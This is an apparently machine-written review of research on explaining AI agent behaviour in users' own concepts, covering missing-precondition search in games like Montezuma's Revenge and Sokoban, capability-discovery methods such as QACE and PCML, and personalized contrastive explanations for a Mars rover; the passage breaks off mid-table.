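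Classifier errors require a further change. Under the strict rule, a single misreading can permanently eliminate the true precondition. If a classifier misses a concept in 0.3% of the states where it is true, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 500 successful samples is 78%. Sreedharan and colleagues had this problem with some of their less accurate classifiers. The true precondition was eliminated, the list became empty, and the program would have reported that the vocabulary was insufficient when no concept was missing.

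The solution is to lower a candidate's probability after a contrary observation and remove it only when the probability falls below 0.01. With the same 0.3% error rate and an even prior, one misreading lowers the probability to about 0.05 for a concept that is true in 95% of states, so the concept stays on the list and its probability can rise again. The confidence in a cost bound has a formula of the same form, where p is the share of all states in which the action costs at least that much.

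### The experiments in two games

The researchers tested the program on foils they produced by playing the games themselves, four in Montezuma's Revenge and one for each variant of Sokoban. In the Montezuma's Revenge foils, Joe walked right where he should have jumped, stepped off a ledge instead of taking the ladder, walked into the skull, and climbed down when he should have waited for a crab to move. The researchers also wrote the ten concepts for each of the two levels.

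For Sokoban, the researchers got the concepts from thirteen graduate students, who each played one of two variants in a web browser and then described the concepts they thought mattered for particular actions. In one variant, the cost of pushing the box depended on a floor switch, which the player turned on or off by stepping on it. The other had the high-cost pink cells. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped descriptions of strategies, along with four concepts they couldn't make sense of. This left 25 concepts for the first variant and 38 for the second. They then trained classifiers for the 18 and 32 concepts that came up often enough in play. The classifiers used images of the game and were right in 99.46% of cases for the first variant and 99.34% for the second.

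The program found the expected concept every time. For the cost questions, its average confidence was above 0.99 in both variants. Most encouragingly, it also worked with a vocabulary that players had written without knowing what the researchers were looking for. But every vocabulary contained the right concept, so the experiments don't measure how often the program signals a problem when that concept is missing. The only false signals in the experiments came from classifier errors.

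The tasks are also small. Sokoban had one box and one target, and every action had a fixed result. Sreedharan and colleagues expect the method to carry over to games with chance events, for instance by explaining the foil's worst run, but they didn't test this. Small tasks are common in this area. A related technique shows the user a similar state where the agent would act differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied it only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

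### What the explanations did for people

The studies of the explanations involved 100 graduate students, none of whom had supplied concepts. Forty of them compared two explanations of why a foil was worse and chose the more useful one. For foils that failed, one explanation named the missing precondition, while the other showed the state with only a note that the action was impossible there. Of 20 students, 19 chose the explanation that named the precondition. For foils that cost more, one explanation tied the costs to concepts, and the other listed the exact cost of every step.

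The paper's main results give 16 of 20 in favour of concepts for the cost question, but its appendix gives 14 of 20. The lower figure is not enough to rule out chance at the usual 0.05 level, because an exact two-sided binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.12. The preference for preconditions is secure whichever figure is correct. That preference is a little surprising, since the alternative was shorter and people often prefer brief explanations, but the alternative gave hardly any reason for the failure. The students rated the completeness of the explanation they chose at about 3.5 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs, and some wanted to know more, such as which actions would have been possible.

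The other 60 students all learned the same five concepts and took a quiz on them. They then played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on the switch before pushing the box. Nobody told them this rule. Whenever they pushed too early, the game ended, an explanation appeared, and they had to start again. For one group, the explanation stated which precondition was missing. For the other, it was a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the screen that most influence a trained agent. The highlighted area always included the switch.

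| | Concept explanation | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Participants counted | 23 | 25 |
| Average time to solve | 43.8 s (± 12.6) | 134.2 s (± 61.7) |
| Average number of steps | 35.9 (± 9.7) | 52.6 (± 11.1) |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and p = 0.038 for steps), but the threefold difference in time probably exaggerates the typical benefit. The researchers asked participants to finish within three minutes, but the saliency group's average of 134 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of ± 62, is possible only if a few very slow players took much longer and raised the average. The number of steps, which was about a third lower with concepts, is a better guide to how much the explanations helped.

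The researchers also discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants didn't report looking at the explanation. This rule is sensible, but it can distort a comparison if one kind of explanation is easier to overlook or ignore than the other.

Saliency maps are also a weak baseline. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used such maps for game-playing agents and found that the conclusions were often subjective and impossible to refute. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, not to explain. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) cites an earlier study in which saliency maps added nothing for people who already saw a selection of an agent's important moments. A map that highlights the switch doesn't show a player whether to step on it or avoid it, whereas "the switch must be on" reveals the solution. Sreedharan and colleagues knew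 of no other method that could explain the situation without extra knowledge of the task. But a group given no explanation would have shown how much the concepts helped and whether the maps did any harm.

*GANterfactual-RL* also gives a reason not to treat the two studies as one result. It showed participants game images altered so that the agent would have acted differently. The images helped participants understand the agents' strategies, but participants found them unsatisfying and got no better at choosing the right agent for a task. Whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them understand the agent and whether they can use that understanding are separate questions. The Sokoban study tested the last of these most directly, though only for one rule in one puzzle.

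### When a wrong reason survives the search

The participants in all these studies read correct explanations. The case is harder when the true cause is missing from the vocabulary but correlates with a concept that is in it. An empty list proves that something is missing (leaving aside classifier errors and "or" rules), but the vocabulary can be incomplete even when the list isn't empty.

In the Zelda variant with the single-charge sword, the search can wrongly conclude that an attack failed because Link had the key, when the actual cause was a spent sword. Here "attack Ganon" is one action in which Link turns to face Ganon and swings. If the attack fails when Link has the key and a spent sword, "doesn't have the key" is one of the candidate preconditions. The search rules it out only if the sampler finds a state in which Link has the key and the attack works.

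Such a state would rule out the false reason, and if no other candidate remained, the program would correctly report that the vocabulary is insufficient. If one in a hundred successful samples is such a state, 500 successful samples will almost certainly include one. If only one in a thousand is, the program will miss it 61% of the time. If the sampler can't reach any such state, drawing more samples won't help.

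The confidence measure doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose Link lacks the key in 60% of all sampled states and in every state where the attack works. After ten samples in which the attack works, the formula gives a probability of 0.994 that "doesn't have the key" is a precondition. The calculation assumes that a concept which isn't a precondition is no more common when the action works than at other times. A concept that accompanies the true cause breaks that assumption, so the program can assign a probability near 1 to a false reason and only 0.511 to a true one, such as the skull.

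The full formula allows for links between concepts by using the probability of a concept given all the others that are true in the state. This helps only when the true cause is one of the listed concepts. For their experiments, Sreedharan and colleagues simplified further by treating all concepts as independent, although they knew that many of the players' concepts overlapped.

They also checked how well their assumptions held in Sokoban. In the switch game, no concept other than the true precondition differed by more than 0.018 between states where an action worked and all sampled states, which supports the assumptions for that game. The corresponding check on costs found differences of up to 0.11. But for the game with pink cells, they left out every concept related to those cells because these were so closely correlated with the cause. Those concepts are the most likely to be mistaken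 for the cause if "on a pink cell" were missing.

Sampling only near the plan and the foil keeps explanations simple. Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out that the first room of Montezuma's Revenge has no sword, so the local precondition for moving left is just "not next to skull", and a user asking about that room doesn't need to hear about swords. However, this shorter rule is false in later rooms. Also, the nearer the samples are to the plan and the foil, the less likely they are to include the unusual state that would expose a false reason.

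In the Zelda case, one could argue that the false reason is true locally. If Link never has both the key and a charged sword in the sampled region, then holding the key does predict that the attack will fail there. But the user asked why the attack would fail and may rely on the answer outside that region, so such an explanation should at least specify the region it covers.

A better safeguard would be to test the reason directly by putting Link back in the state where he failed, taking away the key and attacking again. The attack would still fail, so the key can't have been the whole explanation. This doesn't prove that the vocabulary is incomplete, since two preconditions may have been missing at once, but it would stop the program from presenting the key as the answer. The test requires a way to edit a system state so that one concept changes and the rest stay the same, which a classifier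 can't do because it only recognizes concepts.

More recent systems use a language model to choose what to simulate. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) does this over several rounds. In each round, a program runs a simulation for each of the model's queries and puts the result into words, and the model then writes an interim explanation. At the end, the model combines the rounds into an answer to the user's question. This could expose a false reason faster than random sampling if the model queries the case where Link has the key and hasn't swung his sword. If it doesn't, the same mistake can get through, and there is no list of candidates that would give a warning by running out.

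When the list runs out, the next step is to get the missing concept from the user. Asking for more concepts tends to produce irrelevant ones. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* suggests showing two states side by side, one where the action failed and a similar one where it worked, and asking what is present only in the second. The program then shows more successful states. If the user notices one where the proposed concept is absent, they have to think of another concept. This works if the user knows the concept but forgot to mention it, and if the difference is visible on the screen. The charge in Link's sword may not be visible, and a user who has never thought of swords as having charges would first need someone to introduce the idea.

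## Describing what an agent can do in the user's terms

Users can only ask a "why not" question if they already expected something else. Verma and colleagues point out that most non-experts hesitate to ask about a new AI tool, and often don't know which questions would reveal what it can safely do. Their program works out a list of the agent's capabilities without needing a question from the user. It describes, in the user's vocabulary, when the agent can use each capability and what effects it has.

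An agent's capabilities depend on how it plans and what it has learned, so a software update can change them even when the keys it can press stay the same. A list of those keys would be much easier to produce, but it wouldn't distinguish a bad player from a good one. The program treats the agent as a black box. It needs the agent, a simulator, and the user's vocabulary with a working test for each concept.

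### From recordings to a first draft

The program first gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting system state and a goal state. It records every state the agent passes through and translates each one into the user's concepts. It then deletes repeats and treats every remaining change of description as a candidate capability.

Suppose that in one recording Link stands in cell 6 without the key, turns to face Ganon in cell 5, and strikes. Comparing the descriptions before and after gives a tentative list of the strike's effects: alive(Ganon), at(Ganon, cell 5) and next_to(Ganon) become false, and clear(cell 5) becomes true. The recording also rules out having the key as a precondition, since Link won without it. Not having the key might still be a precondition, because Link didn't have it in the only recorded fight.

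Next, the program replaces the named objects with variables. It goes through the conditions in a fixed order and numbers each object when it first appears, so Ganon becomes 1, Link becomes 2, cell 6 becomes 3 and cell 5 becomes 4. If Link also defeated Ganon from cell 12 in another recording, the two candidates now look the same and the program merges them. The merged rule also applies to neighbouring cells where the agent has never fought.

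The draft can still miss an effect if a capability makes something true that was already true, because the description doesn't change. The draft can also be too detailed, because each step Link takes changes at(Link, cell) and would count as a separate capability. The program therefore accepts a list of the properties that interest the user. Verma and colleagues report six capabilities for the Zelda game: going next to Ganon, going next to the key, going next to the door, defeating Ganon, picking up the key and opening the door.

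### Testing the undecided conditions

For each capability and each concept, a precondition can require the concept to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. The capability can make the concept true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. The program takes two versions that the recordings allow and looks for a query, which is a starting description and a sequence of capabilities for which the two versions predict different results.

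The program turns a query in this form into a series of waypoints, because the agent may not know the user's concepts or recognize "defeat Ganon" as an instruction, and so can't act on the query itself. A fixed list of keystrokes wouldn't work either, since the right keys depend on where Link is and which way he faces. For each capability, the program works out which description should hold afterward and picks a system state that fits it. The agent has to get from each state to the next by its usual method, and the program discards the version whose prediction turns out wrong.

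To find out whether Link must be without the key, the program can use two waypoints. In the first, Link stands beside Ganon and holds the key. The second is the same except that Ganon is gone. If Link must be without the key, the agent should fail to get from the first waypoint to the second. It succeeds, so the program drops the condition.

Verma and colleagues illustrate the step with alive(monster). They compare a version in which Ganon must be alive with one in which he must already be defeated, and the agent's success rules out the "defeated" version. In practice, a recorded fight would already have ruled it out, because Ganon was alive when the fight began. The program could separate "must be alive" from "doesn't matter" only if there were a state in which a defeated Ganon still occupies his cell. The game has no such state, so these two versions cover the same situations and it makes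 no difference which one the user reads.

The condition next_to(monster) is harder to account for. Suppose Link starts across the room from Ganon. If being next to Ganon doesn't matter, Link should be able to reach a state where he stands in that same cell and Ganon is gone. An agent that can plan will manage this by walking over, fighting and walking back. Under the published procedure, that success should remove next_to from the preconditions, yet the published rule includes it. Verma and colleagues don't mention any limit on the route between waypoints, though their program may well have one. The rule is true with or without the condition, but including it makes the rule describe less than Link can do.

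### What the theorems guarantee

Verma and colleagues prove four results about the finished list. For all four, they assume that actions are deterministic and that the abstraction has local connectivity, which means the agent can move between any two system states with the same description.

| Result | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Some capability on the list accounts for every recorded change of description |
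| Maximal consistency | In addition, the recorded runs wouldn't support any further precondition or effect |
| Realizability | Each capability is possible from every system state that fits its preconditions |
| Discovery in the limit | With endless random runs, the chance of finding every capability that the vocabulary can express reaches 1 |

Maximal consistency requires only that adding a condition would contradict at least one run by at least one possible agent, meaning any agent that could have produced the recordings. That agent doesn't have to be the one under test, so the property doesn't establish that each omitted condition is false of the tested agent. It does keep the program from adding conditions without evidence.

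The proof of realizability has two parts. For the cells where the program has observed a fight, local connectivity is enough, because Link can first move to the state in which he succeeded. An agent with a fixed policy might never make that move, so for such an agent the theorem covers only what the keys permit. For every other pair of cells, the proof also assumes that the user's concepts can express the capability as a rule with a definite result. If they can, nothing outside that vocabulary can change how the fight goes in another part of the grid.

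The theorem guarantees that every capability will be discovered in the limit only if each has some chance of appearing in the random runs, and it doesn't bound the number of runs needed. If a capability appears in one run out of a thousand, a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3,000 independent runs. Verma and colleagues generated the recording for each game and grid size in their experiments from the solution to a single random instance, so the theorem gives little assurance that the resulting lists of capabilities were complete.

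### When the vocabulary is too poor for the rule

The theorems' assumptions about the user's concepts seem contradictory. The concepts are allowed to miss differences between some system states, which Verma and colleagues present as a strength of their method. But the concepts must also be sufficient to describe each capability as one whose outcome is certain. The original Zelda game meets both conditions because the user can express everything except the direction Link faces, and Link can always correct that.

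Even with local connectivity, a capability must fit the form of rule the program learns. Each rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, so it can't express "not next to a skull, or has a sword", even for a user who knows both concepts. The rule must also hold for every object of the same type. If one of two doors had rusted shut and the user had no concept for rust, the rule for opening a door would be wrong for that door.

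Both assumptions fail in the variant where Link's sword holds a single charge. The program has to pick one system state for each waypoint, and now the choice matters. Eight states fit "Link beside a living Ganon", and eight fit the same scene without Ganon. The agent can succeed only if the sword is charged in the first state and spent in the second. Only 16 of the 64 combinations meet this condition, so if the program picks at random, the agent will fail three times out of four.

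A failure of this kind can put a false condition into the rule. Suppose the program tests whether the key matters and happens to pick a state where the sword is spent. The agent fails, the program discards the version of the rule in which the key doesn't matter, and the user reads that Link must fight without the key. One unlucky choice of state can produce this error, and the published algorithm has no step that restores a discarded version. The search for missing preconditions could make the same error only through a pattern in its samples.

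Even then, each candidate capability comes from a change the agent really made, so the user still knows that the agent has done this at least once, starting from a state that fits the description. But the user no longer has assurance that the agent can do it whenever the conditions hold. For example, it is useful to know that a household robot has carried a full pan to the table, but that isn't a good reason to trust it with another one.

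Repeating each query with different system states for the same waypoints could expose the problem. In the sword variant, ten random choices would produce both a success and a failure 94% of the time. In a game with fixed results, a mixed outcome would mean either the vocabulary is missing something or the agent's method is unreliable. The published algorithm doesn't include this check.

### Four games and two kinds of agent

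Verma and colleagues tested the program on four grid games from a public collection for game-playing programs. Besides the Zelda game, they used one about cooking tuna pasta, one about pushing blocks into holes to clear a path to some cheese, and one about assembling a snowman in the right order. Each vocabulary had six to eight concepts, none of which covered the direction the player faced.

There were two kinds of agents. Search agents looked for a route between waypoints using A*, a standard search algorithm. Policy agents followed rules that the researchers had written by hand. Both kinds needed more queries on larger grids. Policy agents needed more queries than search agents in almost every case, because many waypoints lay off the path their rules would take, but each query took less time because following a rule is quicker than searching.

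A search agent with enough time fails to reach a waypoint only when there is no way to get there, but a policy agent may fail because its rules lead elsewhere. The description the program learns from a policy agent is therefore closer to what that agent will do, which may be what the user wants to know, but it no longer describes what is possible in the game.

Verma and colleagues measured the number of queries and the time per query. They didn't compare the finished descriptions with a correct list, and they rely on their theorems for correctness. The tests therefore show that the method can run on small games with different kinds of agent. They provide little evidence about how well it works when the vocabulary has a harmful gap, since the only gap the researchers mention is the player's direction, which Link, at least, can change at any time.

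### How the descriptions helped people

To test whether the descriptions are useful, Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Everyone read the rules of the Zelda game. Half then read descriptions of the five keys, and the other half read about the six capabilities. Both groups answered the same five questions. Each question showed two pictures of the game, and participants chose the sequence of keystrokes or capabilities that would lead from the first to the second.

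A sixth question contained its own answer, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong. That left 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. (The paper puts the number discarded at 23, but these figures imply 24.) The capability group answered all five questions faster (p < 0.05 for each). It also gave more correct answers, though the paper reports a significance test only for time.

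Each question had five options, which were strings of keys for the keystroke group and sequences of capabilities for the capability group. In Verma and colleagues' sample question, three of the keystroke options begin with the same ten key presses. The keystroke group had to follow Link across the grid one press at a time, remembering that a key sometimes only turns him. They therefore spent some of their extra time reading, and may also have found the wrong options harder to rule out.

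Keystrokes are a weak baseline, because nobody would describe a robot to its owner by listing its motor commands. A stronger baseline would be a list of capability names without conditions or effects. Early in the survey, each participant in the capability group picked a short phrase for every capability, such as "Defeat Ganon", and the later questions used those phrases. People who had just read the rules of the game could have answered many of the questions from the phrases alone. The study is good evidence for describing behaviour in larger units, but it doesn't isolate the value of the preconditions and effects, which are what all the queries are needed to learn.

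Choosing phrases also tested participants' understanding. They picked from eight phrases for six capabilities. For four of the capabilities, everyone chose correctly. For going next to the door, 9% chose "Go next to Wall", and for picking up the key, 16% chose "Break Key". These are good results, but recognizing the right phrase is easier than explaining a capability unprompted, and the rules had already told participants about Ganon, the key and the door.

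### Capabilities with uncertain outcomes

A robot that tries to pick up a can may drop it, so a description of what it can do should include the probability of each outcome. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) presents QACE, a program that learns these probabilities. The agent has to supply a list of the instructions it accepts, such as pick-item(location, item), because QACE doesn't discover capabilities itself. QACE then learns when each instruction succeeds and what its possible outcomes are.

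Their running example is a robot that serves customers in a café. To pick up an item, it needs an empty arm and a charged battery, and it has to be at the item's location. If these conditions hold, there are three possible outcomes:

| Probability | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | the robot holds the item |
| 0.2 | the battery runs out |
| 0.1 | nothing changes |

QACE first ignores the probabilities and learns only the conditions and the possible outcomes. This leaves a finite number of candidate models, whereas there are infinitely many ways to assign probabilities. As before, it considers three forms for each condition and looks for a query that separates two of them. Because outcomes vary, a query is now a small policy, such as "if the arm is empty and there is an item on the table, pick it up; if the arm holds an item, go to the dishwasher".

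To find such a policy, QACE merges the two candidate models into one planning problem with two copies of every object, one for each model. Each instruction acts on both copies. The goal is a state in which the copies differ, or in which one model allows an instruction that the other forbids. A standard planner then looks for a policy that reaches such a state whatever the outcomes along the way.

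Suppose QACE is testing whether the robot needs a charged battery to move. It tells the robot to move in a state where the battery is charged. The robot succeeds, so moving doesn't require a flat battery. QACE then repeats the instruction in a state that is the same except that the battery is flat. The robot fails, so moving requires a charged battery. If the robot can't carry out the query policy at all, QACE can't yet rule out either model and tries again from another starting state. It uses the capabilities it has already learned to reach useful starting states.

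The agent carries out each query several times (five in the experiments). Once the conditions and outcomes are settled, QACE counts how often each outcome occurred and uses the shares as probabilities. Verma and colleagues prove that these shares converge to the true values with more repetitions, provided that the vocabulary matches the one the true model needs and that there is at least one state from which every outcome looks different. The estimates are rough when there are few repetitions. One test agent gets a flat tyre with probability 0.8 when it drives between locations. By the paper's count, each of this agent's capabilities gets at least 40 samples, which would give that estimate a standard error of about 0.06.

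The theorem about conditions and outcomes requires less of the vocabulary. According to it, a model learned from only some of the necessary concepts is still sound, though not complete. In the proof, this means that every precondition and effect in the model is real, but the listed preconditions may not be enough for success. If the vocabulary lacks battery charge, the model for picking up an item could contain nothing false and still lead a user to expect a robot with a dead battery to lift a can. Even soundness depends on comparing two states that differ only in the concept under test. If battery charge also differs, QACE may attribute the result to the wrong concept.

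Verma and colleagues tested QACE on five simulated agents: the café robot, a warehouse robot, the driving agent, an emergency responder and a lift controller. The largest had 13 concepts and ten capabilities. They measured error as variational distance, the average gap between the model's probabilities for the agent's transitions and the true probabilities, and found it was close to zero for all five agents. QACE learned from a single small problem with at most seven objects, and the test problems had twice as many objects.

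The researchers compared QACE on four of the agents with GLIB, an earlier program that learns by setting the agent goals far from its starting state. QACE needed at most 4% as many samples as one version of GLIB to reach the error at which that version stopped improving. GLIB did slightly better on the warehouse robot, which the researchers attribute to that robot having only two capabilities. But their appendix lists four capabilities for the warehouse robot and two for the driving agent, so either the explanation or the count is wrong.

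### Real chance and apparent chance

A probability in such a model can have two sources, and a program that counts successes reports a percentage for both. Sometimes the outcome varies even when the simulator starts from exactly the same system state, as when a gripper slips on some attempts. Other times, as with the single-charge sword, each system state has a fixed outcome, and it only looks random because the user's description merges states with different outcomes.

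The café robot is an example of both. If the user has no concept for battery charge, the outcomes "flat battery" and "no change" look the same, so the user sees a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance that nothing happens. This is correct for a charged robot. But after one failure, there is a two-thirds chance that the battery is flat, so a second attempt has only a 23% chance of success. If the robot tries once more after each failure, 59% of all attempts succeed, which is too low for first attempts and too high for second ones.

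The difference affects what a user should do. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give the robot a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If the 10% means that the task always works from one starting state in ten and never from the others, retrying from a state where it failed is useless. The user has to change something first, and the description doesn't show what.

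Variational distance can't reveal this problem when both sides of the comparison use the same vocabulary. A model that gives the sword a 50% success rate gets a perfect score if Link succeeds in half of the test cases. If the agent succeeds once and fails once from the same description, a model with fixed results contains a contradiction that somebody could notice and investigate, whereas a probabilistic model just records how often each outcome occurred.

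A tester with a simulator can separate the two sources by restoring a single system state, running the capability many times, and repeating this for other states with the same description. Any variation among runs from the same state is due to chance. If results differ between states by more than sampling error would explain, this suggests that the description is missing a distinction. The tester also has to reset any memory the agent keeps of earlier events, because it could otherwise be another hidden difference between runs.

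### Discovery under uncertainty

QACE relied on the agent to name its capabilities, while the earlier program discovered them but required their results to be fixed. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) presents PCML, a program that discovers capabilities and allows their results to vary. PCML detects changes in the user's description and turns each one into an intent, such as "location 1 is clean". It then tells the agent to achieve that intent from various states and records everything that happens, including side effects.

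PCML also learns rules in which a capability can have different outcomes under different conditions, and those conditions can contain "or". For example, a cleaning robot may need to have its vacuum and either have a charged battery or be at the charger. One limit of the earlier rules was that they could only list conditions that must all hold.

PCML maintains two models. It groups descriptions from which a capability has produced the same set of outcomes. The pessimistic model applies each rule only to descriptions that the agent has been tested in. The optimistic model extends a rule to any description that doesn't belong to another group. Where the two models disagree, evidence is missing, so PCML searches for a sequence of capabilities that will lead the agent there. The finished model is the pessimistic one, which is safer because it doesn't predict outcomes in untested situations.

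Bramblett and colleagues prove that if the optimistic and pessimistic models agree and the program has seen every possible outcome, both match the agent's true model, provided that the vocabulary can express that model. Agreement is not evidence that the vocabulary can do so. For example, if a description covers both charged and spent swords, PCML records "sometimes succeeds, sometimes fails" for it, and the two models can agree on that.

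One of the language-model agents tested used GPT-4.1-mini to move through a 7×7 grid with locked doors, a key and lava. PCML's vocabulary described the positions of the agent and the key only by quadrant. The agent reached the north-west quadrant in 10% of attempts, and along the way it picked up a key and opened a door it didn't need. It fetched the blue key from the south-west quadrant in 80% of attempts when it started in the north-west, but failed when it started near the key.

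Most users would be surprised by these findings, because they would expect the nearer key to be the easier one. But a quadrant contains many cells, and a user can't tell from the 10% whether the agent is equally unreliable in all of them or succeeds only from a few. PCML runs each query 25 times from the same system state, so it has some of the data needed to find out for the first capability in a query, but it then pools the results by description. Twenty-five runs from each of two cells would easily distinguish a 10% success rate from an 80% one, though not reliably 60% from 80%.

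In another test, a robot arm controlled by Llama-3.1-8B put a green block on a yellow one in only about 6% of attempts and picked up the whole tower in 40%. Bramblett and colleagues trace some of the trouble to the vision system, which often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when the two are close together. If the vocabulary has no concept for how close the blocks are, the 6% figure makes the outcome look more random than it is, and a user could raise the success rate by moving the blocks apart. Rare successes are also easy to miss. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success, there is a 21% chance that 25 attempts will all fail. Both language models are small and old, so the percentages matter less than the kinds of failure the method can find.

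On these two tasks, PCML's better variant had an error about 60% lower than random exploration in the grid and about 20% lower with the robot arm. The gain was smaller with the arm because it behaved so erratically. The researchers ran no user study, so it is unclear how well people can use conditional rules with several probabilities each. The rules also apply only to specific objects and places. An earlier version replaced these with variables, as the Zelda program does, but it predicted poorly because the grid agent could fetch the key from some quadrants and not from others that were connected in the same way. One would expect this failure when differences outside the vocabulary affect what an agent can do.

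*Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) checks a learned model by running it alongside the real system. The method starts from a state of the environment and the matching symbolic state, applies the same actions to both, and compares the resulting events, object positions, rewards, lives and resources. Such a probe could detect the spent sword if it started from a state in which the sword was spent. A probe that used only one starting state for each description might miss it, for the same reason that a single waypoint can.

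All of these programs except *SkillWrapper* (2025) take the user's concepts as fixed. *SkillWrapper* uses large pretrained models to invent concepts for a robot's skills, and it derives its criteria for inventing them from the conditions under which planning with the resulting model is sound and complete. It therefore doesn't have to assume that a given vocabulary is sufficient. The concepts are meant to be readable by people, but they may still be new to the user.

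## Choosing which missing details to tell the user

Some agents plan with a symbolic model of their task, made up of actions with preconditions and effects. Every distinction that matters to the agent's planning already has a name in the model, so no program has to discover it from recordings or samples. The user may still not know about it, and describing the whole model would make the one useful detail hard to find among dozens of others.

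In *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations* (2018), Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati proposed a way to choose what to tell the user, which they extended in a journal article, *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (2021). They assume that the user's view of the task is the planner's own model with some propositions removed. Like a user concept, a proposition such as "the battery is above 75%" is true or false of any state. Such a user doesn't know certain facts but has no false beliefs about the others.

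### A lattice of possible views

Their example is a Mars rover that starts at waypoint 0 and has to collect a rock sample at waypoint 1. It plans to drive to the lander, recharge there, drive to waypoint 1 and take the sample. In the planner's model, the last of these actions looks like this:

```
sample_rock
  preconditions:  at waypoint 1, has a store, store empty,
                  battery above 75%
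  effects:        has rock sample, store full,
                  not store empty, not battery above 75%
```

Removing "battery above 75%" deletes it from both lists, from every other action, and from the starting state and the goal. Anyone with the reduced model would think the rover only has to reach waypoint 1 with an empty store, and would see no reason for it to visit the lander.

Sreedharan and colleagues suppose that the user may be missing any of five propositions: that the battery is above 25%, above 50% or above 75%, that the store is full, and that the solar panels are active. If every combination is possible, the user could hold any of 2⁵ = 32 views. The lattice arranges these views by detail, with the full model at the bottom, and each step up removes one proposition. A designer can leave out views that no user is likely to hold.

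Deleting propositions can only remove requirements, so a plan that works in the full model also works in every view made by deleting propositions from it. Users with incomplete views can therefore mistake a failing plan for a working one, but not the reverse. This assumes that an action can't happen when its preconditions are false, as in the journal article. The 2018 paper instead lets such an action go ahead and change nothing, and its rover example gives the reduced models uncertain effects.

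### What the foil reveals about the user

Suppose the user asks why the rover doesn't drive straight to waypoint 1 and take the sample. The user expects this foil to work, so it must work in the user's view. That excludes every view containing "battery above 75%", because the battery starts too low and nothing in the foil recharges it. If none of the other four propositions would refute the foil, 16 of the 32 views remain.

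The program can assume that the user knows as little as the foil allows, without working out which of the 16 views the user holds. This works because extra detail only adds requirements, so an explanation that refutes the foil in the least detailed view also refutes it in all the others. Here, the least detailed view has none of the five propositions, and adding "battery above 75%" is enough to refute the foil. The rover tells the user that sampling needs this much charge, that the battery doesn't have it, and that a reset at the lander would restore it. It doesn't mention solar panels or storage.

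Sreedharan and colleagues also prove that, when the views are formed only by deleting details, the shortest explanation for the least detailed views is the shortest for the user's actual view too. So not knowing the user's view doesn't make the explanation longer.

A different foil calls for a different detail:

| The user's foil | What the user's view must lack | What the rover explains |
|---|---|---|
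| Drive to waypoint 1 and sample | "battery above 75%" | Sampling needs more charge than the rover has |
| Drive to waypoint 1, charge from the solar cells, then sample | "solar panels active" | Solar charging needs active panels, and these are inactive |

Someone who asks the second question probably knows about the battery, but the program doesn't infer this. The foil would also work under a view that lacks both propositions, although its charging step would be pointless, so the program keeps that view as a possibility. It uses a foil only to rule out knowledge that would have stopped the user from proposing that foil.

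The method also avoids a mistake possible in the Zelda variant with the single-charge sword, where a program that samples states may give the key as the reason an attack failed. If the planner's model lists "sword charged" as a precondition of attacking, only that detail can refute the foil, however often the key and the spent sword occur together. But errors in the model can make the answer wrong, and an agent without a symbolic model needs one of the learning methods described earlier.

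### The cheapest answer to several foils

The program measures each detail by the number of changes it makes to the user's model. In one test problem, the user thinks that a rover can send back a soil analysis without having collected any soil. The program picks one of twelve details to explain, which makes 2 changes to the user's model. Explaining all twelve would make 55.

A user may also propose several foils at once, and the program then searches for the least demanding set of details that refutes them all. Two details together refute exactly the foils that one or the other would refute alone. This is because a foil fails when one of its actions, or the goal, needs a proposition that is false at that point, and whether the proposition is false depends only on the starting state and on how earlier actions affected that same proposition.

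This makes the task a version of set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the given sets as possible. Here, the items are foils and each detail is a set. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that deciding whether an explanation with a given number of details exists is NP-complete if a program can build each reduced model in polynomial time. No known method quickly solves every case of an NP-complete problem.

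Their faster alternative is a greedy method. At each step, it adds the detail with the lowest value of

cost of the detail / number of remaining foils it refutes

Here is a constructed case with three foils:

| Detail | Cost | Foils refuted | Cost per foil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.33 |

A and B tie for first. Whichever the method selects first, the other still has a weight of 1 per remaining foil and C's is now higher, so the method selects both A and B, for a total weight of 3. A search for the fewest details would have selected C alone, with a weight of 4.

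The greedy method can also choose details with more total weight than necessary. Suppose detail X has weight 1 and refutes foil 1, while detail Y has weight 3 and refutes foils 1 and 2. The method picks X first because X has less weight per foil refuted. It must then add Y to refute foil 2, which brings the total weight to 4, although Y alone would have refuted both foils with weight 3.

Sreedharan and colleagues limit this waste by stating that the greedy cost is at most ln k times the lowest possible cost if no single detail refutes more than k foils. This can't be quite right, because ln k is below 1 when k is 1 or 2, and no cost can be below the lowest possible one. The usual bound for greedy set cover is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which also grows like a logarithm. It gives 1.5 for k = 2, which allows for the example with X and Y, and about 2.08 for k = 4.

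In practice, the waste was much smaller. Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on 30 problems from each of five standard planning domains. They made a random half of each domain's predicates (the templates behind its propositions) removable, and generated foils by planning in reduced models. With four foils per problem, the averages were:

| Domain | Cost of explaining everything | Lowest cost | Greedy cost | Time, optimal search | Time, greedy |
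|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 90.7 | 17.19 | 18.45 | 25 s | 10 s |
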